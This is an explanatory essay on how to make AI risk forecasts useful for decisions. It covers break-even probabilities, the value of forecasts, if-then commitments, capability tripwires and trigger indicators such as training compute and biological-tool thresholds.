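# Designing AI Risk Forecasts to Trigger Decisions

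## Why many AI risk forecasts change no decision

An AI risk forecast gives the probability that a defined event involving artificial intelligence will happen by a defined date. The event can be a capability, such as an AI system that does the work of a research scientist, or a harm, such as a cyberattack that costs more than a stated sum. Forecasters estimate these probabilities by surveying experts, extending past trends, pooling bets or asking AI models. Companies and governments face decisions that depend on what AI will soon be able to do, such as when to start building a safeguard, whether to hold back a model, and when to open a review.

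*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the policy research organisation RAND, concludes that decision-makers have historically underused forecasts, partly because forecasts seldom show how a decision would alter the outcome. Better accuracy would not fix this problem, which comes from how people write forecasts.

### What the forecasts look like

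Some forecasts give a date for a capability. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) predicted that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive during 2027. The term means, roughly, AI so good that a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on the AI than employ the world's best human team without AI. The update also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Its main evidence was an estimate by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate.

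Dates of this kind change quickly and differ widely between groups. The same group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026), published in April, reports that one forecaster had already moved the date for an easier milestone, the automation of software engineering, from late 2029 to mid-2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May survey on artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that beats strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work for at most five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and, if so, put the year at 2050. Although the definitions do not match exactly and the survey came half a year before the November post, a planner who wants a single date can find respectable support for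 both 2027 and 2050.

Other forecasts give a probability of catastrophe. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), a panel of four AI models estimated the chance that AI will cause the deaths of at least a tenth of the world's population. The median estimate was 0.01% within twelve months, 0.47% by the end of 2030 and 6% by the end of 2050. Human experts had given 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. Some people in the industry are far more worried. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10% (quoted in Harford, *The problem with P(doom)*, 2026).

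### How forecasters keep score

The usual test of a forecaster is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives 20% to each of a hundred events, about twenty of them should occur. Calibration is not enough, because someone who knows that it rains on 30% of days can say "30%" every morning and be perfectly calibrated without helping anyone choose a day for a picnic. Forecasters therefore also use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), averaged over many questions. Lower scores are better, so it rewards putting high probabilities on events that happen and low ones on events that do not.

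The writer Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, supplies an example. In the summer of 2026 leading forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a short list of famous mathematical questions with a million-dollar prize on each, before the year ended. The two possible scores were:

- if AI solves one: (0.05 − 1)² = 0.9025
- if AI does not: (0.05 − 0)² = 0.0025

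AI did solve one, so the 5% forecast scored 0.9025, whereas a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. One bad score is weak evidence against a forecaster, since about one in twenty events that a calibrated forecaster puts at 5% should happen. Alexander argues more broadly that the best forecasters, both human and AI, have underestimated AI progress every year, although some experts he spoke to deny that there is a problem.

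Forecasts of the largest risks cannot be scored in time to be useful. Harford recalls that the psychologist Philip Tetlock proposed to remedy vague punditry by tying the forecast to something measurable, setting a deadline and waiting. Harford observes that waiting is unsatisfactory when the prediction is that everyone will die. A good record on other questions does not show that these forecasts are reliable either. Sarma and colleagues warn that a forecaster can be well calibrated on short-term, well-specified questions, such as next year's test scores, and badly calibrated on long-term, fuzzy ones.

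Forecasts of smaller harms partly avoid this problem, because people can observe the outcomes. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. If such an event does happen, the same experts put even odds on it happening by 2035. Their record on events of that size will be some evidence of their judgement, but nobody knows how well it will predict their accuracy on events a million times larger.

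### What the number leaves out

Even if forecasts were perfectly calibrated and everyone accepted a 20% chance of some dangerous capability by 2030, it would still be unclear who should do what. The head of security at an AI company, a minister and an insurer could all believe the number and carry on as before, each assuming that one of the others should act on it. The number alone doesn't establish what action to take, when it must begin, whether 20% is high enough to justify it, or what should change if next month's figure is 25%. Sarma and colleagues use the same figure to make a related point, that a decision-maker can learn little from a 20% chance about whether a particular course of action would change it.

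Even an accurate forecast can fail to inform a decision. In an old business story that Harford tells, planners at a large maker of mainframe computers carefully forecast world demand for computing power, in millions of instructions per second. The forecast might have been exactly right, but the company needed to know whether customers would buy that power in mainframes, which it sold, or in laptops and game consoles.

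A conditional forecast, which gives the probability of an outcome if some other event or action occurs, comes closer to what a decision-maker needs. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts how likely an AI-caused catastrophe would be under slow and rapid AI progress. Their median forecast was 0.08% by 2030 and 1% by 2050 if progress is slow, and 1% by 2030 and 5% by 2050 if it is rapid. A government can infer from this that the speed of progress matters a good deal. But a minister cannot order or forbid rapid progress with a single decision, and the comparison does not isolate the effect of any one policy. Sarma and colleagues want the condition to be a choice, such as an investment or a diplomatic strategy. Alexander also finds conditional questions more exciting than ordinary ones because they bear directly on policy, but concedes that it is hard to persuade politicians to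 take any forecast seriously.

Some forecasters do draw practical conclusions from their AI forecasts. Lifland and colleagues follow theirs with a call for an industry-wide pause and an international agreement. Their dates, however, assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the post, had explained in August that it forecasts what will happen if progress goes as fast as is technically feasible. This is sensible, because the dates would otherwise mix a technical judgement with a guess about politics. But readers who could slow AI progress cannot tell from the date alone what they would gain by doing so.

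Forecasts also influence behaviour more loosely by attracting money and talent, and occasionally they do much more. Sarma and colleagues cite Moore's Law, which began as an observation about the growth in the power of computer chips. The American semiconductor industry made it the baseline of its technology roadmaps, and firms, investors and governments coordinated their research spending around it. Gordon Moore remarked that companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep up with the predicted pace. Each chip maker could work out what it had to achieve and by when, so the forecast came with an actor, a task and a date. Commercial rivalry pushed companies to meet those targets, but a forecast of catastrophe has no comparable pressure behind it unless someone creates it.

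### If-then commitments

AI companies have tried to build triggers for decisions, starting from the action they would take. An if-then commitment is a promise that if an AI model has a specified capability, the company will have specified safeguards in place or delay until it does. Holden Karnofsky described the idea in a September 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. He had worked on it with METR in 2023 under the name "responsible scaling policies", and he credits the newer term to another paper. The first companies published such policies in late 2023. By the time of the primer, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had fairly detailed ones, though companies have since changed some of their promises.

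In Karnofsky's main example, the "if" is an AI model that can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. He suggests this might mean a better than 10% chance of success for someone with a college education, no deep expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months. The "then" is that the company may offer the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting such advice, and must store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, so securely that a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A company that cannot do both should not release the model, or even keep it.

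The commitment is meant to prepare for dangerous models without slowing development before there is a danger. A company whose models lack the capability pays for little beyond capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do a given dangerous or important task. This also makes the commitment a compromise between people who disagree about when the capability will arrive. Those who expect it soon can expect strong safeguards soon, and those who think it is decades away can sign the same document believing it will cost them almost nothing.

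The commitment specifies who must act and what they must do, which "20% by 2030" does not. It has no date because setting one would revive the disagreement that the compromise was meant to avoid, but leaving it out has a drawback.

### Why the missing date matters

The lead time of a response is the time from the decision to start it until it works. If a safeguard has a lead time of a year and the company starts on the day a test finds the dangerous capability, it must spend that year either holding the model back or going without the protection it promised. To avoid both, it has to start a year before the capability appears, which means acting on a forecast.

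The Carnegie Endowment primer gives reasons to think lead times are long. When Karnofsky wrote it, getting models to reliably refuse harmful requests without refusing nearly everything was an open problem, with no guarantee of a solution by any particular date. Anthropic had said several of its teams needed to "greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of getting the next level of safeguards ready in time.

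Companies can gain some warning by setting the test to go off when a model is near the capability but has not reached it. This margin is measured in capability, so how many months of warning it gives depends on the speed of progress. If a safeguard needs twelve months and the test goes off six months ahead at the historical pace, the company is six months short. If progress doubles in speed, as METR estimated for Anthropic, the warning shrinks to three months and the shortfall grows to nine. Lifland and colleagues note that METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times, which would mean between about four and a half and two months of warning. These figures hold only if the dangerous capability advances in step with everything else, and it may well not. Still, a margin that looked generous when a company wrote its policy can become too thin if progress speeds up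 and the policy stays the same.

In its spring survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median forecasts from experts, forecasters with proven records and the general public all fell between three and four hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of three hours and six minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. A team planning to be ready for three-hour models in December would have needed to be ready by May.

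When the safeguard is late, the commitment works only if the company keeps its promise to delay, which is the part it faces the most pressure to break. Karnofsky himself did not expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities in the long run. He accepted that early commitments might include an escape clause that applied if a rival who had made no such promise was close to building a more capable model. A company that starts work on the safeguard early enough may have it ready in time and not need to delay.

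Companies can therefore use the two tools together, as the Carnegie Endowment primer describes. A company that forecasts the dangerous capability in "N years" can work backwards from that date and give its teams the people and money they need to finish by then. An early version of OpenAI's framework went further and made the forecast part of the condition. The company would harden its security if its models reached a "high" level of risk or if it forecast that they would.

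Sarma and colleagues prefer not to make such conditions binding. They point out that AI systems have passed professional exams and exhausted tests meant to last for years, yet no single milestone led to a dramatic change in policy. They would rather use indicators to structure a continuing assessment, with concrete triggers for reconsideration, than commit to specific responses in advance. Their caution about naming the right threshold beforehand is fair, but the history they cite is weak evidence against commitments, because nobody had promised to act if an AI system passed a bar exam.

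Three older fields have worked on parts of the problem. Pandemic modellers use scenarios, which are projections of what would follow from stated assumptions, with no claim about how likely those assumptions are. A health ministry can learn how full its hospitals would be with schools open and with schools closed, even when nobody can put a probability on the course of the epidemic. Intelligence agencies attach words such as "likely" to ranges of probability, because a minister may otherwise have a different number in mind from the analyst who wrote the word, and they state separately how far they trust the evidence. Central banks announce in advance the conditions under which they would raise or cut interest rates. This lets lenders and firms prepare, and it makes it harder for central banks to change course unnoticed.

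## Starting from the decision

A forecast can trigger a decision only if someone has worked out what the decision is. Before asking anyone for a probability, a team should write down who decides and by what date, what the options are, how long each option takes to work, whether it can be undone, and which forecast would change the choice.

Take an invented AI company whose next model is due in nine months. The company has made an if-then commitment not to release any model with a certain dangerous capability, such as giving a novice serious help with a biological weapon, until it has strong safeguards in place. Building them takes nine months and costs $40 million. The company has not finished training the model, so it does not know whether the model will have the capability. It can describe its decision like this:

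| What to write down | The company's answer |
|---|---|
| Who decides | The chief executive, on the advice of the head of safety |
| Options | Start the safeguard programme now, or wait for tests of the finished model |
| Deadline | Today |
| Lead time | Nine months |
| Reversibility | The company can cancel the programme, but it cannot recover months lost by waiting |
| Forecast that could change the choice | The probability that the finished model will have the dangerous capability |

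Forecasts often fail because no specific person is named as responsible. For *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) interviewed 25 American national security professionals about why intelligence agencies had made so little use of crowd forecasts, even though these often beat traditional analysis. One interviewee said that in government, "when everyone is responsible for something, no one is responsible."

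The deadline for choosing is the date the company will need the safeguards minus the lead time. Here, that deadline is today. A forecast made in three months, however accurate, would come too late to prevent a delay unless the programme had a cheap first stage that the company could begin in the meantime.

Reversibility matters because new evidence will keep arriving after the choice. A company that starts the programme can cancel it if the danger later looks smaller, and save whatever it has not yet spent. But if it waits and the danger later looks larger, it may be unable to make up the lost time, however much it spends. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that the company will finish the programme if it starts.

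### The break-even probability

If the company starts now, it pays $40 million whether or not the model turns out to be dangerous. If it waits and the model is harmless, it pays nothing. If it waits and the model is dangerous, it has to hold the model back while it builds the safeguards in a hurry, and the lost sales, the extra expense and the programme come to $200 million.

Call the probability of a dangerous model *p*. The average cost of each option is:

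- start now: $40 million
- wait: *p* × $200 million

The two are equal when *p* = 40/200 = 0.2. Above this break-even probability, starting costs less on average than waiting. At a probability of 30%, starting costs $40 million and waiting costs an average of 0.3 × $200 million = $60 million, so the company should start. At 10%, waiting costs an average of $20 million, so the company should wait.

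The break-even probability also shows which changes in a forecast matter. A fall from 25% to 15% would reverse the decision, but a rise from 30% to 50% would not, even though it would alarm the head of safety.

Meteorologists call this the cost-loss model. *Predictability and economic value* traces it to work by Ångström in 1922 and uses ice on a road as an example. Someone can pay a known cost to protect against the ice or risk a larger loss, and the cost divided by the loss is the break-even probability. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, treats a ratio of one to ten as typical for people who use weather warnings. They should protect themselves even when the chance of bad weather is only 10%, although nine times out of ten it won't come.

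Two people who accept the same forecast can therefore be right to act differently. Sarma and colleagues mention a government official and a venture capitalist who weigh security risks against the benefits of innovation differently. Each has a different break-even probability, and if the probability lies between the two, a better forecast will not lead them to the same decision.

The rule minimises the average cost over many decisions, which suits a city that decides every winter night whether to grit its roads. A company that faces the choice once, and that a $200 million loss might ruin, has reason to start at a probability below 20%. Stephenson considered a month of daily forecasts of a hazard that strikes on one day in thirty, with the same one-to-ten ratio. A forecaster who wanted the lowest average loss would accept false alarms on about 8% of harmless days, compared with about 23% for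 one who wanted to limit the losses in an unusually bad month. The $200 million also leaves out any harm to the public, which would be another reason to start sooner.

### What a forecast is worth

The company can use the same figures to work out how much it should pay for a better forecast. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the value of information as the largest reduction in expected loss that a signal could bring, compared with the best fixed action. At a probability of 30%, the company's best fixed action is to start now, which costs $40 million. The value of a forecast is therefore measured against that $40 million, not against the $60 million that waiting would cost.

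Suppose that a panel of specialists can examine an early, smaller version of the model today and either raise an alarm or not. The panel has a hit rate of 80%, which means that it raises an alarm for 80% of the models that turn out to be dangerous. It has a false alarm rate of 20%, which means that it also raises an alarm for 20% of the harmless ones. It is easiest to follow what happens by imagining a hundred companies in the same position, thirty of which have a dangerous model on the way:

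- Among the 30 dangerous models, the panel raises an alarm for 24 and misses 6.
- Among the 70 harmless models, it raises an alarm for 14 and correctly passes 56.

The panel raises 38 alarms, and 24 of them concern dangerous models, so an alarm lifts the probability of danger from 30% to 63%. Of the 62 models without an alarm, 6 (about 10%) are dangerous. The break-even probability of 20% lies between 10% and 63%, so each company should start the programme if it gets an alarm and wait otherwise.

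The 38 companies that start pay $40 million each, or $1,520 million together. The 6 that wait and turn out to have a dangerous model pay $200 million each, or $1,200 million. The total is $2,720 million, an average of $27.2 million per company. Without the panel each would have paid $40 million, so the panel's forecast is worth $12.8 million. With a perfect forecast, only the 30 companies with dangerous models would pay for the programme, and the average cost would fall to $12 million. No forecast could therefore be worth more than $28 million to this company.

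Now suppose the company had initially put the probability of a dangerous model at 5%. Of a hundred such companies, five have a dangerous model, and the panel raises an alarm for four of them. It also raises 19 false alarms among the other 95. Only 4 of the 23 alarms are real, so an alarm increases the probability to just 17%, still below the break-even probability. The company should wait whether or not it gets an alarm, so the forecast is worth nothing. Following the panel's advice would raise the average cost from $10 million to $11.2 million.

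The panel is equally good at its job in both cases. What differs is how close the company was to changing its mind:

| Probability before the panel reports | After an alarm | After no alarm | Value of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | 1% | $0 |
| 20% | 50% | 6% | $19.2 million |
| 30% | 63% | 10% | $12.8 million |
| 60% | 86% | 27% | $0 |

At 60% the company should start the programme even if the panel raises no alarm. The forecast is worth most at 20%, where without it the company would have no reason to prefer either option. The Australian weather research centre CAWCR notes that weather forecasts likewise have the greatest relative value when the event's usual frequency equals the ratio of cost to loss.

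Stephenson gives a general condition for a warning to beat never acting. If *H* is the hit rate, *F* the false alarm rate, *r* the ratio of cost to loss and *p* the probability before the warning, then:

*H* / *F* > [*r* / (1 − *r*)] × [(1 − *p*) / *p*]

For the panel, the left side is 0.8/0.2 = 4. At a starting probability of 5%, the right side is 0.25 × 19 = 4.75, so the warning fails the test. The panel must also meet his matching condition for beating a policy of always acting, so it is useful to the company only if the starting probability is between about 6% and 50%.

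The condition is much harder to meet for rare events. If the starting probability were 0.5%, close to the AI models' estimate for a catastrophe by 2030, the hit rate would have to be about fifty times the false alarm rate. A panel that caught 80% of dangerous models would have to raise false alarms on no more than 1.6% of harmless ones. A loss much larger than $200 million, as a catastrophe would certainly be, would relax this requirement, but someone would have to estimate that loss and defend the estimate before the forecast could justify a decision.

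A forecast can therefore change people's beliefs a lot and still be worth nothing to them. At 5%, an alarm more than triples the company's estimate of the danger without affecting what it should do. In *CruxBench*, Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026) score questions by how far the answers move beliefs. They asked eight AI models to propose smaller questions that would help answer larger ones. For instance, a fall in data-centre investment over the next six months might help predict whether the United States will have a recession within two years. For each proposal on 293 larger questions, they measured how far the betting price on the larger question moved when the smaller one was settled. The strongest models tested, all since superseded, did only slightly better than a baseline that used random timing.

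How much an answer would change people's beliefs is a sensible measure of a question's usefulness when nobody knows who will use the answer or for what. Dai and colleagues also point out that different measures of usefulness can rank the same questions differently. A company that has written down its options and costs can apply a stricter test by asking which answers would move its estimate past the break-even point.

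### Choices that change the odds

Sarma and colleagues argued in their RAND review that decision-makers underuse forecasts partly because the forecasts do not show how a choice would alter the outcome. The company's forecast seems to have this fault because the safeguard programme would change the losses from a dangerous model but not the probability that the model is dangerous. That single probability is still enough for the company if someone has written the losses with and without the programme beside it.

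A government that is considering export controls to slow a rival's AI programme hopes to change the probability itself, so it needs one forecast with the controls and another without them. If a policy costs *C* and lowers the probability of a loss *L* from *p*₀ to *p*₁, it pays for itself when (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *L* is greater than *C*. With the company's figures, a $40 million policy would have to lower the probability of a $200 million loss by more than 20 percentage points.

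In *Forecasting in Policymaking*, Spokojny (2022) proposes that forecasters estimate each policy option's chance of success and compare it with the status quo. Officials would begin with the problem and list their goals in order of priority, stating each as an outcome that can be checked. They would then list possible policies, break each one into steps, and turn each step into a forecasting question. For a proposal to send American weapons to Ukraine, the questions include how many weapons the United States can deliver, how many Ukrainian units will learn to use them, and how likely Russia would then be to retreat or to use nuclear weapons. Officials would also ask how likely Russia would be to do either if no weapons were sent.

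The method could reveal the weak step in a plan before anyone spends money on it. But it requires many more forecasts, and errors in the early steps carry through to the later ones. Spokojny concedes that nobody has rigorously studied how well conditional forecasting works, and expects officials to resist forecasters who intrude on their work. The forecasts are also hard to check, because only one of the options ever happens. If the government sends the weapons, nobody will find out whether the forecast for not sending them was accurate.

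### Policies that do not depend on the date

Some decisions need no forecast of when advanced AI will arrive. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments build technical expertise, the ability to test AI systems, and forums for international coordination, which they argue will be useful whether transformative AI comes in 2030 or 2050. By contrast, strict near-term safety requirements make sense only if it is coming soon, and a wait-and-see approach to retraining workers assumes that it is not.

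A policy is robust when every plausible probability is on the same side of the break-even. A better forecast would not change that choice, so an official who commissions one is wasting time. Sarma and colleagues ask what forecasting is for if the best strategy is to build general capacity. They answer that it helps officials notice when to revisit the policies that do depend on dates. This is reasonable, and it implies that governments should spend their forecasting budgets mainly on those policies.

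The review also weighs the consequences of acting too early against those of acting too late. The usual argument is that acting late is much worse. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, companies may release dangerous systems without safeguards. If it arrives in 2050, a government that prepared in the 2020s will have bought testing equipment and hired experts earlier than necessary, but both will have been useful in the meantime.

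Sarma and colleagues point out, however, that early action has drawbacks that are easy to overlook. Premature regulation can burden start-ups more than established companies, hamper defensive uses of AI, and discourage research without anyone noticing its absence. They also warn that the argument from lopsided costs, taken to extremes, can justify almost any amount of precaution. For example, if the invented company's head of safety replaced the $200 million loss with $20 billion because the worst case could be terrible, the break-even probability would fall from 20% to 0.2%, and nearly any forecast would justify the programme. The estimate of the loss therefore deserves as much scrutiny as the probability, because an error in either can reverse the decision.

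Different policies should also respond to different kinds of evidence, according to the review. Governments can base help for workers on effects they can observe, such as job losses and falling wages, although the programs that deliver it take years to set up. Support for research should stay steady whatever the forecasts. Security measures should respond mainly to what AI systems have been shown to do, without waiting for widespread use.

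A demonstration would come too late for the company, though, because the company would still have nine months of work to do. Sarma and colleagues partly address this by advising that security policies assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, since being caught unprepared is much worse than building model-testing capacity too early. That is a good default when preparation is cheap. It is less convincing for a $40 million programme against a danger with a 5% probability, where the company would do better to use the actual figures.

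### From a forecast to a recommendation

An exercise in 2026 tried to get people from a forecast to a recommendation. In February the Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting launched a competition in which participants received five forecasts, with the reasoning behind them, and had to advise a political leader on what to do. The forecasts covered events in the following 18 to 24 months:

- how autonomously AI systems would be able to work
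- changes to jobs in British finance and IT
- the possible bursting of an "AI bubble" in the markets
- decisions by G20 countries on weapons that act without human control
- biological threats that language models might make easier to carry out

Each participant chose a forecast and wrote a short brief on a template modelled on the advice that ministers receive. The template had room for the background, up to three options with their risks, costs and means of implementation, and a recommendation. Doing nothing could be one of the options. Participants could disagree with the forecast if they explained why. Judges with experience in fields such as energy, national security, the military and AI policy graded the 29 submissions.

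James Newport, the centre's executive director and a former adviser at the British Treasury, ran the competition because he thought most AI policy work only reviewed technical risks. Such work is of little use to an official who has fifteen minutes to read a brief and must recommend something within two days. In his view, policy essentially consists of predicting what the future will probably be like and how an intervention would change it, and policy reports rarely make either prediction explicit.

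The submissions that Newport singled out show how much a forecast gains from being written for a particular decision-maker. One dealt with India's exposure to a crash in the AI chip market, and another with British military doctrine on autonomous weapons. A finance ministry in another country could start from the same market forecast and need quite different advice, because its options and potential losses would be different.

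The exercise provides limited evidence. The judges could assess whether the advice looked usable, but no minister had asked for it, and good marks do not show that it would have improved a decision. The organisers planned to take the best entries to people in government, which would be a harder test. The template also covered options and costs but not the probability at which the writer would change the recommendation, which a trigger needs. Without it, an official who receives the brief in April and sees the forecast fall by half in June has to guess whether the advice still holds.

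### When nobody will state the options or the losses

An obvious objection is that real decision-makers seldom list their options before a meeting and almost never estimate how bad failure would be. AI companies have been vague too. *Where Would Good Forecasts Most Help AI Governance Efforts?* notes that Anthropic promised security strong enough that certain attackers were "unlikely" to steal its models, in a version of its policy that did not define the word. A reader could not tell whether a 10% or a 40% chance of theft would break the promise.

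American intelligence agencies provide the best evidence for the objection. From 2010 to 2020 they ran an internal prediction market, in which staff bet points on world events. It collected about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people, which were more accurate than the predictions in traditional intelligence reports. Yet one person Samotin and colleagues interviewed estimated that only 10 to 20 finished reports had ever cited the market.

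When asked about obstacles, 60% of the interviewees mentioned bureaucratic politics, such as the lack of any office responsible for the tool. Decision-makers' lack of interest came up in 56% of the interviews, often because they saw no way to act on the numbers, and 48% of interviewees thought too few people knew how accurate the forecasts were. Only 8% mentioned difficulty of use. The sample was small and came largely from the researchers' own contacts, and the answers are opinions about causes. Still, the interviewees had seen the system from the inside, and many did not think accuracy was the main problem.

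One interviewee argued that most high-stakes foreign policy choices do not depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%. That may well be true of many choices, but nobody can know which ones without a rough idea of the break-even probability, the point at which a different choice becomes better. A change from 20% to 40% would alter the decision if the break-even were 30%, but not if it were 60%.

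Decision-makers who refuse to state their losses still act on an implicit estimate of them. If the company's chief executive accepts a 30% probability and decides to wait, waiting makes sense on average only if a late start would cost less than about $133 million. A colleague who thinks the true figure is $200 million can now dispute that specific estimate. The two may have spent weeks arguing about the probability when they disagreed about the loss.

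The estimate can also be rough. Suppose the company can say only that a late start would cost between $150 million and $400 million. The break-even probability is then between 10% and 27%, so if the forecast is 30%, the company should start the programme whatever the exact cost within that range. It needs a more exact cost estimate only if the forecast falls between 10% and 27%. If people cannot agree even on a rough probability, they can compare how each option would perform in several scenarios.

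These replies work for someone who is willing to do the exercise, but some people have good reasons not to. One interviewee suspected that middle managers feared numerical forecasts because they would leave a record of who had been wrong. A written break-even leaves a similar record of the decision-maker's errors. If the chief executive signs a note setting the break-even at 20%, then waits when the forecast is 30%, and the model turns out to be dangerous, everyone can see that the chief executive failed to act on the agreed threshold.

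For that reason the pressure probably has to come from above. Most of the interviewees who complained of a lack of interest thought one senior "champion" could overcome it by asking for the forecasts and controlling some of the money. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* recommends giving policymakers a simple, formal way to request forecasts on questions relevant to their work. This would help with the missing options, because officials need some idea of what a forecast is for before they can request it.

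Even a clear trigger is worth little if people ignore it. Roulston and Smith, in *The boy who cried wolf*, note that the cost-loss model describes how people should respond to a warning, but many do not respond at all. They add a compliance rate to the model, the probability that someone who receives a warning acts on it. If the invented company relied on its panel but acted on only half of the alarms, its average cost would be $43.6 million, more than the $40 million it would pay by starting the programme at once. Even if the panel were free, the company would have to act on at least 61% of the alarms for the panel to be worth consulting. The Federation of American Scientists also recommends regularly reviewing how forecasts influenced decisions, which over several years would give an organisation a fair estimate of its own compliance rate.

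## Choosing what the trigger watches

A warning can prompt action only if someone has chosen what to measure. A trigger's indicator is the quantity it depends on, and its threshold is the level at which action is supposed to follow. The invented company relied on a panel's verdict about an early version of its model. It could instead have watched the resources going into the model, the results of capability tests, incidents after release, or a forecast of future harm.

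A good indicator is closely linked to the harm and moves early enough to leave time for the response. Outsiders can check it, and the company it constrains cannot easily manipulate it. It is hard to find an indicator that meets all four criteria. Deaths from an AI-assisted attack are a direct measure of the harm, but they come too late for a company that needs nine months to build safeguards. The number of chips in a data centre is known long in advance but is a poor guide to what the finished model will do.

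### Training compute

Training compute is the number of calculations a developer uses to train a model. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if this number exceeds 10²⁵. Before training starts, a developer has to know roughly how much compute it will use. An auditor can inspect the bills for chips and electricity.

Training compute is only weakly linked to harm, however, and the link is getting weaker. The economist Abaluck (2026) points out in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* that developers no longer disclose what outsiders would need to estimate the training compute of most recent models. Training compute is also a poorer guide to the capability of reasoning models, which do much of their computing when they answer a question. A developer could stay under a training threshold and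 gain capability by letting the model work on each answer for longer. A threshold could also miss specialised biological models, which can be hazardous with far less compute than a general chatbot needs.

Compute still helps a regulator decide which companies to examine. If the threshold covers a harmless model, its developer pays for some unnecessary tests, which does much less harm than holding back a useful product.

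### Karnofsky's tripwires

If-then commitments depend on measured capability. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, calls the capability in such a commitment a tripwire. AI companies had published several tripwires without explaining how they chose them, so he proposed five criteria:

- **Threat:** There is a plausible account of how the model, if widely released without special safeguards, would add to the risks society already faces.
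- **Difficulty:** Reducing the risk could take demanding safeguards. If something quick and cheap would do, the company should do it as soon as the risk looks at all plausible.
- **Damage:** Without those safeguards, there is a nontrivial chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion.
- **Testability:** The description is specific enough to guide the design of a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in practice.
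- **Timing:** The capability might emerge relatively soon.

The damage criterion counts only the harm that remains after society has reacted, so it excludes more than one might expect. For example, an AI model could be very useful to fraudsters, but banks would respond to the early cases by spending more on detection, perhaps with the same kind of AI, before the losses became enormous.

Karnofsky arrived at six tripwires. Two concern chemical and biological weapons: helping a novice make a basic one, and helping a state programme develop advanced ones. Two concern cyberattacks, and he thought the case for these was probably weaker. The other two are making professional persuasion dramatically more cost-effective and automating AI research.

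Karnofsky's tripwire for basic weapons is close to the main example in his earlier primer: a model that can advise a novice as well as a human expert, giving the novice a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Few people now have the necessary knowledge, and fewer still would want to use it. A model that could replace the expert would remove this protection. Karnofsky uses the COVID-19 pandemic, which cost trillions of dollars in lost output, as a guide to the possible damage.

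The safeguards are again reliable refusals and secure weights, but Karnofsky adds that the danger also depends on defences elsewhere. Effective controls on DNA synthesis, for example, could reduce the danger without any change to the model.

The ideal test would give determined novices basic equipment and the model, tell them to make and release a weapon, and compare their success with that of a control group that had only search engines and textbooks. Nobody can run this experiment, so a limit eval would substitute safe tasks of similar difficulty, such as laboratory work on a pathogen that cannot spread between people. Companies can start with cheaper tests, such as multiple-choice questions, provided that a model that fails them would also fail the limit eval.

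A model that fails an easy test is probably safe in this respect, but passing one doesn't show whether a model is dangerous. Easy tests therefore become less useful as models improve. Karnofsky argues that if a model does well even on the limit eval, there is no practical way left to show that it lacks the capability, so the company should act as if it may well have it. That is a sensible place to put the burden of proof, but laboratory studies with volunteers are slow, and the next model may be ready before the results are.

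A company can also get a reassuring score by testing its model half-heartedly. Karnofsky notes that evaluations need to approximate the best that anyone could do with the model, so the testers have to be skilled and want to succeed. This is a reason to have outsiders run the tests, or at least watch them.

### RAND's scheme for biological tools

Karnofsky's tripwire for novices concerns a model that gives advice. Biologists also use specialised AI tools that design proteins or predict how a virus will mutate, and he acknowledged that these might need their own tripwires. Berke, Haydon and colleagues (2026) propose an if-then scheme for these tools in *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a RAND report dated 8 December. The scheme matches hazardous capabilities with risk thresholds and policy responses, including steps that policymakers can take in advance.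 They argue that no existing mechanism ties safeguards to specific advances in these tools, and that current arrangements cannot respond to a new hazard in near real time.

RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* describes a workshop of specialists who strongly favoured modular frameworks of this kind. They also wanted to move from broad hypothetical scenarios to specific, measurable indicators.

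A rule can combine a capability, a threshold and a response, as in this invented example with illustrative numbers. The capability is predicting which mutations help a virus evade immunity, and the threshold is 70% accuracy on unpublished laboratory results for a harmless virus. A developer whose tool reached the threshold would have to restrict the tool to vetted researchers. The government would start setting up the vetting system when a tool reached 50%. Otherwise, a developer could reach 70% and be willing to comply, but nobody would be ready to do the vetting.

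Tools that anyone can download have to be tested before release, because the developer cannot recall the copies. Training data may give an earlier sign. A biological model needs large amounts of suitable data, so a government can watch for new datasets that would make a hazardous capability possible.

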